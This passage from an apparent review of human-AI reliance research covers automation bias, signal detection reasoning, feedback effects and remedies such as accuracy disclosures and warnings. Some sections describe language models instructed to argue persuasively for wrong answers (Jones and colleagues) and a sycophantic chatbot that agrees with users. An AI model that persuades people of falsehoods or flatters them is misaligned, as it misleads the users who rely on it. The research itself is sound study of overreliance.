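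| | Error-free advice | Flawed advice | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages probably understate the effect of each wrong recommendation, because three of the flawed group's six recommendations were sound. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, the flawed group's leading diagnosis was right only about 62% of the time on the other three. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to the medical news service NEJM Clinician, so some of those who avoided the planted errors may never have seen them.

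Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from any source has this effect. Physicians might have done just as badly after reading the same mistaken diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter. If so, "automation bias" is the wrong name for what the trial measured, which was the harm done by bad advice.

The trial cannot resolve this objection because both groups received AI advice. A third group would need to receive identical flawed recommendations that they believed came from a human specialist. If this group also scored about 73%, the AI label would have made no difference. A higher score would suggest that physicians defer more to an AI, and a lower score would suggest that they defer more to a specialist. A lower score is quite possible, since the Danish physicians in Huang and colleagues' experiment gave less weight to an AI tool than to an equally accurate dipstick. A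 fourth group with no advice would show whether flawed AI advice is worse than none.

The objection matters less to a hospital, since a wrong diagnosis harms the patient wherever the physician got it, than to understanding the role of expectations. Unlike the researchers who gave people different descriptions of the same system, Qazi and colleagues varied the advice rather than what physicians expected of it, so their trial cannot show that high expectations caused the errors. Twenty hours of training did not make these physicians immune to wrong advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial of a different remedy.

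### When a wrong answer comes with good reasons

A good explanation can raise a user's opinion of a language model's answer. When a person's explanation is hesitant or muddled, the person is often unsure. A language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so its fluency is much weaker evidence of accuracy than a person's.

In the signal detection model, a persuasive explanation makes both right and wrong answers look less suspicious. If it lowers the apparent evidence of error by 0.5 for every summary, the colleague who expects a 10% error rate would catch 11% of errors instead of 24%, the same as if they had expected a 5% error rate. A user can therefore start with a correct expectation and still accept too many wrong answers.

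Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested the effect of explanations on 257 medical students at a teaching hospital in Wuhan. Each student read 15 cases and, for each one, divided 100 percentage points among five treatments. They then saw GPT-4o's recommendation, with or without an explanation, and divided the points again. GPT-4o was right about 73% of the time on the full set of questions, compared with 62% for the students on a preliminary test. The researchers paid the students according to how much probability they put on the right treatment.

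The researchers used Bayes' rule to work out how accurate each student seemed to think GPT-4o was. For example, a student might give a treatment a 30% chance of being right before GPT-4o recommends it. If the student believes GPT-4o is right 73% of the time, and that its errors are spread evenly over the other four options, the student's estimate should rise to 82%. If it rises to 93% instead, the student has treated GPT-4o as about 88% accurate.

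| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Implied accuracy of GPT-4o when its advice was right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| Implied accuracy of GPT-4o when its advice was wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |
| Probability put on the right treatment when the advice was right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| Probability put on the right treatment when the advice was wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |

When correct advice came with an explanation, students treated it as though the model were right 88.2% of the time, 15 points above its true accuracy. But they already treated correct advice without an explanation as 83.9% accurate, so the explanation accounts for less than a third of the gap. Some of the gap may be justified, because a student who recognizes the right treatment has good reason to be more than 73% confident in that recommendation.

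The figures for wrong advice are better evidence of overreliance, because students who could recognize errors should have treated such advice as much less than 73% accurate. The students treated it as 79.2% accurate when it came with an explanation. Those whose first choice had been right lost the most. After GPT-4o recommended a wrong treatment, they put an average of 36% on the right treatment when GPT-4o gave no explanation and 21% when it gave one.

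Explanations still helped overall in this experiment. They raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 when it was wrong, and GPT-4o was right often enough for a net gain of 3.3 points. If the two effects stayed the same size, explanations would improve average accuracy whenever the model was right more than about 44% of the time. That calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which is seldom true in medicine.

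Khanna and colleagues also measured expectations by asking students, before each recommendation appeared, to predict how certain they would be after seeing it. Students due to receive explanations expected to be more certain, but only by about 3 points on a scale from learning nothing to becoming completely certain. Students made these predictions throughout the 15 cases, so most predictions reflected experience with earlier recommendations as well as prior expectations.

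The format of the advice had a larger effect on what students expected. Some saw a single recommendation, while others saw GPT-4o's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. The second group expected to learn less and gave the advice less weight. Khanna and colleagues found that when the advice was wrong, explanations did more harm in this group (−6.6 points against −3.1). They suggest that a good explanation turns stated uncertainty into false confidence, but given the margins of error, the two effects may not differ. Even with explanations, students who saw probabilities put more weight on the right treatment after wrong advice (11.6%) than those who saw a single recommendation (7.3%).

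### Longer answers and weak evidence

Even the length of an explanation can affect how accurate people think an answer is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 Americans to estimate the chance that answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all now obsolete, were right. Each person judged 40 answers to multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects or short trivia questions.

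In one set of experiments, researchers varied how confident the model sounded and how much it wrote. The longest explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest responses gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which were right. Given a right answer and a wrong answer chosen at random, the chance that a person rated the right one higher was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, where guessing would give 50%. That difference is too small to suggest that the extra text affected people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

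With the models' ordinary explanations, the figure was 59% to 60%. The figure for the models' internal probabilities was 75% to 78%, so these probabilities contained information about likely errors that people could not get from the text.

A figure of 59% corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.3. Under the signal detection model, someone with so little ability to recognize errors does best by accepting nearly everything. Even if they expected 30% of answers to be wrong, they should reject fewer than one wrong answer in a hundred, because almost any answer they find suspicious is still more likely to be right than wrong.

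People in the multiple-choice experiments chose the same option as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Accepting the model's answers, including the wrong ones, was often the best they could do without looking anything up.

When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases in which the model's wording matched its internal confidence, people were better at judging which of the model's answers were right. But people's own answers were no more accurate, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell a person what the right one is.

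People also overestimated the models partly because of which questions they saw. The researchers chose questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 got only about half of the multiple-choice questions right. Even someone who knew how well the models usually did would have been too optimistic about their answers to these questions.

The same thing can happen when an organization uses AI for easy cases and sends the hard ones to people. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers gave people 122 items on which an AI model had low confidence. The model was wrong on 76 of them (62%), and people who saw its outputs adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. A reviewer who knows a system is right 95% of the time overall may apply that figure to the cases where it is most likely to fail. Reviewers need to know the error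 rate for the cases they receive.

### Errors that reading does not reveal

In the signal detection model, the evidence is given, but users often have to produce it themselves. A program can look correct and run without errors, yet give wrong results for an input nobody has tried. Until someone tries that input, the user may have little evidence to weigh.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people who supervised a coding agent. The agent sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect. The researchers recorded people's actions, gaze, physiological signals and confidence. People who missed silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not reveal the defect, while others saw evidence of it and misinterpreted it.

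These failures have different explanations. Someone who runs the program once and sees a plausible result learns almost nothing about the defect, so d′ is close to zero whatever they expect. Someone who sees a wrong total and assumes that they entered the data incorrectly has misinterpreted evidence of the defect. High expectations could contribute to both failures, since a person who thinks the agent rarely fails has less reason to design a demanding test and more reason to blame themselves for a strange result. The experiment varied the agent's work but not its reputation, so it does not show how much expectations contributed.

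## What users learn with and without feedback on errors

A user who expects few errors checks few answers, and so finds few errors. Errors the user misses cannot lower that expectation, so the user has no reason to check more. Telling people when the system was wrong can break this loop. But people can learn little even from plenty of feedback, particularly if it doesn't directly show whether the AI helped.

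### How a high expectation protects itself

Marta's assistant can seem as accurate as she expected simply because she misses most of its errors. Suppose she checks the assistant's answer against the tax rule for one invoice in ten, picked at random, and assumes the other answers are right. Even an assistant that was right only 60% of the time would then seem about 96% accurate to her.

She could avoid this mistake by counting only the answers she checked. But with only ten checks in 100 answers, she would still have about a one-in-five chance of finding no errors from her actual assistant, which is right 85% of the time.

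Because Joel checks everything, he can correct his low expectation of the assistant. If the vendor improved it until it was right 97% of the time, he would discover this and might sensibly stop checking. If another update then made it worse, he would be slow to notice because he would no longer be checking.

The separate links in this loop are better supported than the loop as a whole. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which introduces a questionnaire on complacency, cites research in which people who trusted automation more monitored it less effectively. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* notes that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error. Ten million hours is about 125 working lives, so hardly any operator would ever see one. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a study of ways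 to help people verify AI answers, found that people who accepted more answers also trusted the AI more. It suggests that the effect "may be cyclical", with trust reducing scrutiny.

Doubting an AI in general may not be enough to make users check its work. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), novices used ChatGPT to make charts. Several trusted charts because they looked clear, without recognizing the charts' design flaws. Some said they distrusted ChatGPT with complicated graphs, yet participants rarely verified its work. ChatGPT also failed to identify a problem with any of the 42 charts that were unusable or hard to use.

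Survey results differ on how common checking is. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees trusted AI output without checking it. More than half reported mistakes at work from relying too much on AI, so many of them eventually discovered some errors. But in *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68% of chatbot users said they always checked factual content, and 8.5% said they rarely checked anything. The surveys used different questions, and people may exaggerate how careful they are.

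Many users in *Verification Without Distrust* described checking as a habit rather than a response to doubt. Such a habit would break the loop in which people who expect no errors don't check, and so don't find any. The errors users most often gave as reasons for doubt were wrong calculations and invented references, which are fairly easy to confirm. Checking might never reveal that a chatbot gave bad career advice.

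### Advisers that are always right or always wrong

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on whether people learn how much to rely on a language model. Participants answered 30 questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first four conversations, a helpful model always argued for the right answer, a mixed one did half the time, and an unhelpful one never did. In the fifth, the model always disagreed with the participant's original answer. Some participants saw the right answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback.

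The first three experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4.5, since withdrawn, and students at one American university. The table shows how often the model changed a student's answer in the fifth conversation.

| | Helpful model | Mixed model | Unhelpful model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: feedback, unsure of answer | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: no feedback, unsure of answer | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: feedback, confident of answer | 67% | – | 21% |
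| Experiment 3: no feedback, confident of answer | 38% | – | 48% |

With feedback, students relied much more on a helpful model than on an unhelpful one. Without feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had always been right (48% versus 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant).

Learning that a model was usually right also made students more likely to follow it when it was wrong. In experiment 3, the last question was one that students had originally got right, with an average confidence of 95%. The model gave an argument for the wrong answer, whatever its earlier record. Students who had received feedback on the helpful model's earlier successes had good reason to trust it, and 67% of them gave up their right answer to follow it. Without that feedback, only 38% did so.

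The design made it very hard to learn without feedback. The researchers chose four early questions on which each student was confident but right only half the time. The helpful model disagreed with the student's two wrong answers, and the unhelpful model disagreed with the two right ones. Both models therefore agreed with the student equally often, and the student could tell them apart only by the quality of their arguments. Someone who uses a chatbot for a subject they know well would learn more from its disagreements.

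The arguments gave students some information. In the early conversations of experiment 3, models without feedback on their answers persuaded students 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 48% when arguing for a falsehood. Yet students who had resisted false claims did not become warier of the model later. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were confident enough to keep their own answers, but not confident enough to conclude that the model was unreliable. This caution was reasonable, because 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

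In experiment 1, 61% of students accepted the unhelpful model's final answer even after clear feedback that it had been wrong four times. When there are only two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can choose the opposite answer. Students' earlier experience with chatbots might partly explain why so many still followed the model. Under the beta-binomial rule, someone with a firm prior of (18, 2) would still expect the model to be right 75% of the time after four errors.

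Students also did not learn from feedback why the model was wrong. Those with the unhelpful model thought honest mistakes and instructions to mislead them were about equally likely explanations. The researchers had in fact instructed the model to argue for wrong answers.

### Where the high starting point comes from

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and "is lost rather than gained". In experiment 4, which used GPT-5 and gave everyone feedback, the model's answer prevailed in 83% of disagreements in the first conversation. By the last conversation, the figure for a helpful model was 90%, not a significant increase.

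However, 83% leaves little room for improvement. Experiment 3 left more room because students were confident in their own answers, and the helpful model persuaded 67% of those who got feedback and 38% of those who didn't. With about 50 students in each group, chance would rarely produce so large a gap. So people do seem to gain trust from a good record when they start with a reason to resist.

The high starting point may also be due more to the model's arguments than to people's expectations of AI. In experiment 3, some students saw only a one-line message in which "the LLM Assistant" stated an answer. At their first disagreement, about 30% of those who went on to receive feedback switched to the model's answer, compared with 61% to 74% of students who had a conversation with it. Both groups knew or could easily guess that they were dealing with an AI system, but only the students who had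 a conversation were given reasons for the model's answer.

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The 263 people who received advice were US adults recruited online. Across all five conversations, they agreed with the model 83% of the time and with a human adviser 65% of the time. A good record also helped the model more than it helped human advisers. In the last conversation, a helpful model persuaded 90% of people and a mixed one 55%, compared with 51% for a helpful human and 45% for a mixed one.

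These humans were other participants, not experts, and about half the time they had to argue against their own answer. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the model, though physics teachers might have done much better.

The result does not show that people prefer advice because it comes from an AI, either. The researchers called both the human and AI advisers "an advisor". While 94% of people recognized the model as an AI, 53% of those with a human adviser also thought they were talking to an AI. This belief made no detectable difference to whether the human persuaded them.

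The study design limits how far these findings apply. The researchers chose difficult questions on science, probability, logic and general knowledge, and students got about half of them right, no better than guessing. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers and had only five short conversations, all in one sitting. Only the student experiments tested people without feedback. The researchers also told the models to defend wrong answers, and models may argue differently for mistakes they make without such instructions.

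### Patients who recover whatever the label

People may see the outcome of each decision and still draw the wrong conclusion. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, physicians decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

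The patients' labels made no difference to their recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, with 118 other physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues define the correct rating as the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

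| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% | – |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Physicians in both experiments treated "highly sensitive" patients more often and thought the drug worked better for them. Those in the second experiment also thought a useless drug worked. Physicians in the first experiment rated the AI's reliability 3.65 out of 5 on average after seeing all 60 outcomes.

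A physician's belief in the labels could produce evidence that seemed to support them. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 "less sensitive" ones, only because physicians gave an effective drug to more of the first group. To discover that the labels were wrong, a physician had to compare recovery among the treated patients in each group rather than total recoveries.

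In the second experiment, each group would have about 21 recoveries in total. But a physician who remembered mainly the treated patients who recovered would recall about 16 "highly sensitive" patients and 8 "less sensitive" ones. The recoveries of untreated patients show that the drug did nothing, but physicians saw few such recoveries among the "highly sensitive" because they treated most of that group.

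Vinas and colleagues attribute the results to a combination of three biases. Automation bias leads physicians to accept the labels. Confirmation bias leads them to use the drug where they expect it to work. When they then see many treated patients recover, they develop a causal illusion, the belief that one thing causes another when the two merely occur together often. Physicians who gave the drug to more of the patients labeled "less sensitive" also rated it as more effective for those patients, as this account predicts. But they may have given it more often because they already thought it worked.

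The physicians had some excuse for continuing to believe the labels. In the first experiment, a physician would typically have treated 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. Even if the physician had carefully tallied recoveries, the difference in recovery rates would have had a margin of error of about 28 percentage points, too large to rule out a moderate difference. The disease was also unfamiliar, and Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to a classification system can be sensible when people have no knowledge of their own.

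The belief that the useless drug worked is harder to excuse. Across both groups, a physician would typically have seen 34 or 35 treated patients and about 25 untreated ones. That evidence made an effect of more than about 25 points unlikely, yet the average rating was 57. Some physicians may have understood "effectiveness" as the share of treated patients who recovered, which was 70% in both experiments and very close to their ratings for the "highly sensitive" group. That would make the illusion smaller than it looks but would not explain why they rated the drug lower for the other group.

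Every physician in the study saw classifications from an AI, so the study does not show that the AI label mattered more than any other label would have. An earlier study by the same researchers found similar results with members of the public and a classification that it did not describe as AI-based. In the new study, physicians' attitudes to AI did not predict how much they followed the classifications.

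### Developers who felt faster

Professionals can also misjudge an AI's effect on work they know well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on large software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced.

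Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had reduced their time by 20%. They had actually taken 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting reductions of 39% and 38% respectively.

Unlike Marta, these developers noticed the AI's errors. Three-quarters said they read every line of its code, and as a group they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They were also fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times.

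The developers recorded their own times, but they could not see how long the same task would have taken with AI instead of without it, or vice versa. Each developer did only about 15 tasks, of very different sizes, and did each one once. The slowdown became visible only when the researchers combined everyone's times and adjusted for difficulty. A developer who remembered the AI quickly solving a hard problem had no equally vivid memory of the time it had added to other tasks.

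Becker and colleagues suggest that optimism may have contributed to the slowdown, because developers could have stopped using AI if they had realized it was slowing them down. But some may have been willing to work more slowly if the work felt easier. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", and 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial.

The result applies to experienced people working on code they knew well, and the tools have improved greatly since. METR (2026) repeated the trial from August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time, AI reduced working time by an estimated 18% for the original developers (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals included zero.

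METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it. As in the physicians' experiment, people's expectations affected which comparisons they could make. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to adjust for the missing tasks and developers. It estimated a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a large one.

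Developers may well be right that AI now speeds them up, but their estimates of how much are unreliable. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents reported smaller gains in the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times, perhaps because AI led them to do more tasks that were quick but not very important.

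METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR tentatively suggests that the staff knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed and so lowered their estimates. They may also have overcorrected, or done work for which AI was less useful.

### What the feedback could show

The students, physicians and developers received very different kinds of feedback.

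| | Feedback | What it took to judge the AI | Independent way to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, with feedback | The right answer after each question | A count of right and wrong answers | Little, as students did no better than guessing |
| Jones and colleagues, without feedback | None | Judging the model's arguments | Little |
| Vinas and colleagues | Whether each patient recovered | Comparing recovery rates with and without the drug for each label | None beyond the outcomes, as the disease was invented |
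| Becker and colleagues | Visible errors and recorded times | Comparing many similar tasks with and without AI | Strong for the code, weak for the time saved |

Students who received feedback could judge the model one answer at a time. A single recovery or finished task showed much less about whether the drug or AI had helped, because the patient might have recovered without the drug and the developer might have finished sooner without AI. Expertise helped the developers judge whether the code was good, but not whether AI had saved them time.

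These differences may explain why the students learned more, but only Jones and colleagues varied the feedback while keeping the task the same. The physicians might have failed because they could not remember the recovery rates, or because they believed the labels so firmly that they disregarded the rates. Showing some of them a running table of recovery rates for treated and untreated patients would help separate these explanations. If those physicians still thought the drug worked better for the "highly sensitive", poor memory could not be the main reason.

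## Ways to correct expectations and what they mean for human oversight

Users often get too little feedback to learn how reliable an AI system is, so designers and regulators have tried to correct users' expectations by publishing accuracy figures, adding warnings, or letting people practise with a system that fails. These methods can make people more suspicious without improving their judgment, so a method succeeds only if it helps people both accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

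### How much a correct expectation can achieve

The signal detection model gives a rough idea of the possible gains. Suppose again that 10% of 1,000 contract summaries are wrong, and that Marta reads them all but expects only 2% to be wrong. Her firm could correct her expectation, which would make her more willing to reject a summary that looks odd. Or it could make errors easier to see, perhaps by showing the relevant clause beside each sentence, which might raise her d′ from 1.5 to 3.

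The table shows the total harm in each case. Rejecting a correct summary counts as one unit, and missing an error counts as either one or nine units.

| | Accept everything | Expect 2% wrong | Expect 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed error = 1, d′ = 1.5 | 100 | 97 | 88 |
| Missed error = 1, d′ = 3 | 100 | 44 | 34 |
| Missed error = 9, d′ = 1.5 | 900 | 610 | 408 |
| Missed error = 9, d′ = 3 | 900 | 175 | 120 |

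If both mistakes are equally harmful, correcting Marta's expectation reduces the harm only from 97 to 88, while making errors easier to see reduces it to 44. Her expectation matters more when missed errors are the more harmful mistake, but making errors easier to see still helps more. A correct expectation also has a benefit that the table leaves out, because someone who expects more errors has more reason to read the summaries at all.

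### Stating accuracy in advance

In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) tested three ways of setting users' expectations for an email assistant that highlighted meeting requests. They set its accuracy at 50%, below the roughly 75% that people in early tests expected. One design showed the 50% figure on a gauge, another gave examples of the assistant's decisions, and the third had a slider that let users make it highlight more or fewer sentences.

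In the first study, people who saw the gauge expected an accuracy about 12 percentage points lower than people who did not. On average, those who saw it still estimated above 50%, although they had just read the correct figure.

In the second study, people handled 20 emails with one of two versions of the assistant. One version missed eight requests and raised two false alarms, while the other missed two and raised eight. With the version that missed more requests, people who had seen one of the designs accepted the assistant more readily than people who had seen none (5.2 against 4.6 on a seven-point scale). With the version that raised more false alarms, which people liked better, the designs made no significant difference to acceptance. Kocielnik and colleagues also found no significant difference in how accurately or quickly people did the task.

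The designs therefore made some users happier with an assistant that was wrong half the time, without measurably improving their work. Greater satisfaction may benefit the company selling the assistant, but it is not evidence that users' judgment improved.

Users also could not tell from the gauge's 50% figure whether to doubt the highlights or the emails without them. In the version that missed many requests, five of the seven highlighted emails contained a request, but so did eight of the 13 unhighlighted ones. In the version with many false alarms, most of the highlights were wrong.

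### Choosing which likelihood to disclose

In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) compared three kinds of accuracy figure for a system that raises alarms. The first is overall accuracy, the share of all cases the system gets right. The second consists of the hit rate, which is the share of real threats that set off an alarm, and the correct rejection rate, which is the share of safe cases that don't. The third consists of predictive values, which are the share of alarms that signal a real threat and the share of silences that occur when there is no threat.

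People easily confuse hit rates with predictive values. Suppose an airport scanner has a hit rate and a correct rejection rate of 95%, and 1% of bags contain a threat. Of 10,000 bags, 100 contain a threat and 95 of these set off the alarm, but so do 495 of the 9,900 safe bags. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are real.

In Du and colleagues' experiment, 60 students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while looking for people in drone photographs. The two tasks were on separate displays, and students could see only one at a time. An automated detector sounded an alarm when it detected a person. 30% of the trials contained a person. Every student used two detectors, one with an overall accuracy of 74% and one with 90%, but saw only one kind of performance figure.

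| | Overall accuracy | Predictive values | Hit and correct rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silences accepted unchecked, weaker detector | 47% | 84% | 38% |
| Silences accepted unchecked, better detector | 80% | 91% | 60% |
| Correct detection decisions, weaker detector | 84% | 86% | 85% |
| Correct detection decisions, better detector | 90% | 91% | 90% |
| Total score, weaker detector | 10.6 | 11.0 | 9.9 |
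| Total score, better detector | 12.2 | 12.2 | 11.4 |

When the weaker detector gave no alert, it was right 92% of the time, and students who knew this predictive value rarely checked the photographs in those cases. Students who saw hit and correct rejection rates checked far more often, but their decisions about the photographs were no more accurate. They also did worse at tracking, which lowered their total scores. The predictive values helped students avoid unnecessary checks but did not help them recognize errors. Students who saw the overall accuracy also had higher total scores than those who saw hit and correct rejection rates.

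When 92% of silences are right, Du and colleagues treat accepting 92% of them as ideal. But if all silences look alike, the checking rule implies a person should check all of them or none. The experiment also gave every group figures, so it cannot show that disclosing a likelihood is better than disclosing nothing. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, even though their behaviour did.

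Huang and colleagues gave the Danish physicians sensitivity and specificity, the medical terms for hit rate and correct rejection rate. The physicians saw these figures whether they had the AI tool or the dipstick, so the format of the figures cannot explain why they gave the AI tool less weight, though it may have made both results harder to use.

### Warning people that AI can be wrong

Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. The notice is true whether the assistant is wrong 2% or 30% of the time, and it gives users no reason to doubt one answer more than another.

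*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a notice of this kind in a 400-person experiment with logic questions and estimates of quantities in images. Other participants saw uncertain words highlighted, or received advice that implied an answer without stating it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes the experiment and reports that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behaviour. Making advice harder to use can change how much people rely on it without helping them tell good advice from bad.

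A notice may also lose its effect as users learn to ignore it. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* suggests showing it mainly to new users, or only when errors are especially likely. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises the possibility that some users will take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trust the system more.

More specific warnings can change people's opinions of an AI without much changing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic AI, meaning one that tends to agree with its users, and some saw a banner throughout the chat. A banner that only identified the system as AI did not significantly change how people saw it. Banners that disclosed its sycophancy made it seem less objective, and one that also described the effects of sycophancy slightly lowered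 ratings of its answers. But the warnings had limited effect on how much its advice swayed people, and people felt just as understood and cared for. Personal dilemmas seldom have a known right answer, so the experiment cannot show how much of the remaining influence was harmful.

### Practising with failures

Seeing a system fail seems to affect people more than hearing that it might. In a 2008 experiment reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid reported faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. During training, it missed two of ten faults for half the students and worked perfectly for the others.

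In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then failed to report the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% missed this fault, compared with 18% of those who had practised with failures. The students with practice had also looked up more information while the aid was silent, about 19 items a minute compared with 14 for the warned students. When the aid missed another fault later, the two groups did about equally well. The warned students had apparently learned from a single failure during the test what the others had learned in training.

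However, the lesson was narrow. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, about three-quarters of the students followed it, whichever training they had received. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result, in which practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them look harder for unreported faults. People can reasonably judge an aid's alarms and diagnoses separately, since one may be more reliable than the other. But because they do, training has to include each kind of failure they will need to catch, which is difficult with a chatbot that can fail in many ways.

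Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* (2010) that practice did reduce errors of the same kind. They warned all 88 students in a similar simulation to check every diagnosis. At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen it fail followed this diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen one wrong diagnosis at the start. Among students who worked with the aid for two hours, those who had seen an early failure checked 97% of the relevant readings, compared with 92% for those who had not, and didn't take significantly longer.

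Checking did not protect everyone. Five of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to refute it. Reichenbach and colleagues think that most of these five did not take in what they saw.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, even among experts. These experiments are consistent with that if "prevent" means "eliminate", but a fall from 20% to 5% is still a large improvement. It is less clear whether people also rejected more correct diagnoses, because the researchers measured only how often they followed wrong ones.

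### An accuracy figure and a traffic light

After a first trial of how flawed advice affects AI-trained physicians, Qazi and colleagues tested a remedy in 2026. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the recommendations.

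The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a confidence score and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour. Under the trial's registered plan, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's test accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between. For example, if ChatGPT's test accuracy were 90%, an average confidence of 85% would produce a red light.

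The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that the package helped, but not that correcting expectations caused the gain, because everyone in the treatment group received both the accuracy figure and the traffic light. The accuracy figure is the same for every case, so it can change a physician's general level of suspicion but not which recommendations they suspect. The traffic light points to particular recommendations. In the signal detection model, the figure moves the cut-off while the light adds evidence. The light alone might have produced the whole gain.

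Separating the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the light would take four groups of physicians, shown the figure alone, the light alone, both, or neither. The physicians would also need to estimate ChatGPT's accuracy before and after seeing the figure. A physician who expected 80% and then read 95% would have reason to become less careful.

The 7.6-point gain is also an average over sound and flawed recommendations, so it does not show how much came from rejecting errors and how much from making better use of good advice.

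The light might work less well in a hospital, where the mistakes would be ChatGPT's own. In the study, the researchers planted the errors, so other models had a fair chance of detecting them. The plan included GPT-5.1 among the three models rating the advice. A model may be less likely to flag its own mistakes, and models trained on similar material may make the same ones.

### Ratings used to rank and train models

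Developers also rely on human judgment before a model reaches most of its users. They ask people which of two answers is better, then train the model to produce the kind of answer people prefer. Public leaderboards rank models by similar votes. If a model's reputation affects these choices, its scores will partly measure that reputation.

Morabito and colleagues found that people still rated an oversold chatbot more highly after using it. To correct for this, they propose that raters either judge models without knowing which is which or first report how good they expect each model to be.

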